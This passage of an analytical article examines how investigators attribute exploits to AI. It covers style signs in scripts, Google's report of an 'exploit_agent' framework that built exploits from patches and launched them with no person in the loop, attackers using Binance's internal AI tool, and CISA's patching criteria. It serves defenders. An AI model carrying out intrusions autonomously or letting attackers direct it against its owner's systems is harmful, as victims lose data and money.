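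An investigator who sees the signs knows that the script is one of the 6,445. The probability that a model wrote it is

(1,080 + 4,860) / 6,445 = 92%

and the probability that AI found the flaw is

(1,080 + 10) / 6,445 = 17%

Before looking at the script, the investigator would have put the probability that a model wrote it at 49.5% and the probability that AI found the flaw at 10%. The signs are twelve times as common in model-written scripts as in human-written ones, but less than twice as common when AI found the flaw as when a person did. Most scripts with the signs come from people who found a flaw themselves and had a model write the script.

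Better ways to detect AI-written scripts would barely help investigators tell whether AI found the flaw. Even with proof that a model wrote the script, the probability that AI found the flaw would be 1,800 / 9,900, or 18%. Investigators need a different kind of evidence, such as a record of the search, to raise that probability much further.

These results depend on assumptions, and nobody knows the real values for criminals. If AI found half of all exploited flaws, the signs would make it 65% likely that AI had found this one. If people who found flaws themselves also used models for 90% of their scripts, the probability would stay at 10% despite the signs. As more programmers write code with AI, style will therefore become less useful for working out how someone found a flaw. The 92% depends less on the assumptions, but it would fall to 75% if the signs appeared in 20% of human-written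 scripts instead of 5%.

### Google's agent framework of November 2026

Six months later, Google had stronger evidence in a different case. Riley reports that Google found a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed staging server, a machine that attackers use to prepare and support their operations. The framework was connected to several language models, some commercial and some running locally. It continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update to find the flaw that the update fixed. It then drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

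In September, Google wrote that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind against real targets, but according to the November report, this has changed. The evidence is mainly the tool itself and the other files on the same server. These included data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, installing web shells (hidden programs that let an intruder control a website) and removing rivals' web shells. Data about the victims suggest that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

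This is good evidence that AI wrote exploits and that the framework launched them without waiting for a person. The stolen data also make it unlikely that the server belonged to a researcher running an experiment. But attackers could have stolen the same data through password guessing and web shells, without using exploit_agent. To link the framework to a particular theft, investigators would need to match one of its exploits to a victim's records. Riley reports no such match and doesn't say how many of the exploits worked.

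"No human in the loop" also applies to only one stage of the operation. A person still had to set up the server and give the framework access to the models, and probably chose the targets. The configuration file contains a comment in Russian with the instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". This reads like advice from a chatbot, so a model may have written the file as well. The use of Russian is at most a hint about the operator's nationality.

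Every flaw the framework used had already been found and fixed. Google repeats its view that attackers may find exploiting such flaws more efficient than hunting for zero-days. The case is evidence that known flaws have become cheaper to exploit, but it is weak evidence about the cost of finding new ones.

Other attackers in the November report gave AI a smaller role. They used open-source agent frameworks to automate individual steps, including during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Counting all these cases as "AI attacks" would combine very different degrees of automation.

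### Errors in both directions

Attackers can remove the signs of AI from their code, for instance by deleting the comments. In the invented example, a model would still have written 29% of the scripts that show no signs of AI. The attackers who clean up their code are probably also the more careful and skilled ones, so the cases that investigators recognise may come disproportionately from careless groups. Many attackers do seem careless. Google found malware with comments that described blocks of code as unused. Attackers it links to Russia had used the malware against Ukrainian organisations, and Google thinks they had asked a model for harmless filler to disguise what the program did.

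The signs are just as easy to fake. A skilled group could add clumsy comments to make its work look like a beginner's, or to suggest that a model found a flaw that came from an insider. Style should therefore never be the only evidence for an important conclusion.

Exploit code that doesn't work causes a different kind of error. Anyone can ask a model for an exploit as soon as a flaw becomes public, and the code it writes may look convincing but not work. GPT-5.5 failed most ExploitGym tasks, even though it could test its work. Exploits for new flaws that people publish straight from a model, without testing, will probably fail more often.

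Such code can lead defenders to rush to install an update because an exploit seems to be available, and neglect a flaw that attackers are really using. They may also run the code against their own systems, see nothing happen and wrongly conclude that they are safe. An invented severity score adds to the confusion if somebody copies it into a report. Before reacting to published exploit code, a security team should find out whether anyone has made it work on a vulnerable copy of the software, and it should not treat a failed test as evidence that the flaw is harmless.

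Most exploits made with AI are probably never identified as such. Hultquist told Axios that for each zero-day Google can trace to AI, there are probably many more. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, and investigators often see the effects of an exploit without obtaining its code. In the invented example, scripts for AI-found flaws show the signs 54.5% of the time. If investigators recovered one script in five, they would see the signs for only about 11% of the flaws that AI had found, and they still couldn't be sure that AI had found them. One public case is therefore compatible with AI playing a part in very few zero-days or in a large share of them.

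Many of the organisations that report AI attacks also sell protection against them. Google's May report includes a link for arranging a product demonstration, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* promotes both the findings and the company's defences. Palo Alto Networks concludes from the GTG-1002 campaign that companies need to shift immediately to machine-driven security, which it sells.

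Security companies can have a commercial interest in a finding and still be right, and they see attacks that nobody else does. A more useful question is whether a statement helps or hurts the company making it. Google's report that Android malware used Gemini to navigate victims' phones is credible partly because it embarrasses Google. Google's statement that criminals did not use Gemini for the zero-day is convenient for the company, but only Google can search Gemini's logs.

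### Whose AI mattered in the Binance theft?

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of October 30 initially reported that the attacker may have got in through an engineer's compromised laptop. The same day, a commentator predicted a "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). On November 3, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI was making hacking much easier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) interpreted his remark as attributing the breach to AI tools and predicted that security budgets would grow.

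Binance's own account, published the same day, said the attackers used fake job interviews and one of the company's internal AI tools (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). According to the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the operation began in June. The attackers compromised two engineers' computers using a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, and eventually moved the money through a third engineer's computer. On October 20, they used the internal AI tool to help reach two more engineers' machines.

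Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the victim's AI was new, not the attacker's. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials, were familiar, and Segal said "none of it required a model."

Segal is right that people could have done all of this without AI, but that doesn't show that they did. The attackers may have used a chatbot to write the recruiter's messages, for example. Zhao was speaking generally and gave no evidence about this theft. Of the two accounts, only the one about Binance's internal tool is supported by specific published evidence. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but Segal's main advice, to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, doesn't require it.

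The two explanations call for different defences. If the theft succeeded because of the attackers' AI, other exchanges should prepare for faster and more numerous attacks. If it succeeded because of Binance's AI, they should limit what their own AI tools can access and who can give them instructions. The theft is not evidence that finding bugs has become cheaper, because none of the steps Segal lists depended on a newly discovered vulnerability.

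### When should the label change what a defender does?

Evidence that an agent ran an attack should change how defenders respond, because the intruder may move faster than people can meet and decide what to do. In the PaperCut campaign, one break-in led to administrator rights over the victim's whole network within minutes. A security team that expects such attacks should let its systems cut off a suspicious machine without waiting for human approval. It should also check everything it has on the internet, because an agent that attacked one system has probably tried the rest.

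If AI found the flaw, the software's maker should look for similar ones. Anyone using the same model may find other mistaken exceptions in the login code. The maker would be safer assuming that someone will find them soon, even though GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mostly found different flaws. Once a fix is available, who found the flaw makes little difference to people who only use the software.

If attackers are turning updates into exploits automatically, defenders are racing to install each update before attackers build an exploit from it. Defenders have often taken comfort when no exploit code is public, but that is much less reassuring now that attackers can make their own within a day. This applies to every update for exposed software, whether or not anyone has linked an exploit to AI.

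Evidence that a model wrote an exploit should change very little about how defenders respond, because the victim suffers the same harm as from a person's script. Detection rules that look for the exact text of a script will become outdated sooner, since attackers can use a model to rewrite it with little effort. Rules based on what an exploit does to a system should last longer.

For deciding which flaws to fix first, evidence of exploitation, exposure and impact is a better guide than AI attribution. CISA based its June 2026 directive to federal agencies on these factors. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the deadline for each flaw by four questions:

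1. Is the vulnerable system exposed to the public?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
4. Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, an agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must also check whether attackers have already used it to break in. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, 180 days from June 10, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, made its matching rules mandatory by the same date.

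None of the questions is about whether AI found the flaw or wrote the exploit. The directive does cite AI as a reason to act faster in general, because it may shorten the time between an update and an attack. AI should affect how quickly defenders work overall, but an AI label on one flaw is a poor reason to prioritize it over another.

Attribution can still matter if it helps to answer one of the four questions. If an agent has carried out every step of an attack on real systems, the answer to the automation question is yes, even if exploiting that flaw once required human judgement. The evidence about exploit_agent helps to answer that question. The tutorial-like comments in the May zero-day have no bearing on exposure, exploitation, automation or control. An organisation that used the affected tool would have had to ask whether its copy was reachable from the internet and what an intruder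 with a stolen password could do there.

At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. At those rates, an agency with 10,000 open vulnerabilities would have 100 urgent ones and could put off 6,000. Most of the benefit comes from putting off the 6,000, because that frees staff to deal with the 100.

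It is less certain whether agencies can meet the deadline. CyberScoop cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time they took was 43 days, about 14 times the new limit. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. The rise in reported vulnerabilities makes this harder, because 1% of a larger total means more emergencies.

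The criteria also have gaps. CISA's list can lag behind attackers, and it lacked most of the newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck's test machines recorded, so defenders should treat reliable evidence of exploitation from another source as equivalent to a listing. Deadlines for installing fixes also don't help with a zero-day that has no fix. In that case, defenders can only take the system off the internet, restrict who can reach it, or watch it closely.

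### Questions to ask about a report of an AI-made exploit

- Does the report claim that AI found the flaw, wrote the code, ran the attack or only helped, and does it give evidence for that particular claim?
- Would the same evidence exist if a person had found the flaw and asked a chatbot to write the script?
- Did the software's maker already have a fix when the attacker built the exploit?
- Has anyone made the exploit work, and was that in a test or against a real target?
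- What did people do, from choosing the target to using the stolen data?
- Did the AI belong to the attacker or the victim?
- What has the reporting organisation withheld, and does it sell a product that the finding would promote?
- Does the report change what is known about exposure, exploitation, automation or impact? If it doesn't, the flaw should keep its place in the queue.
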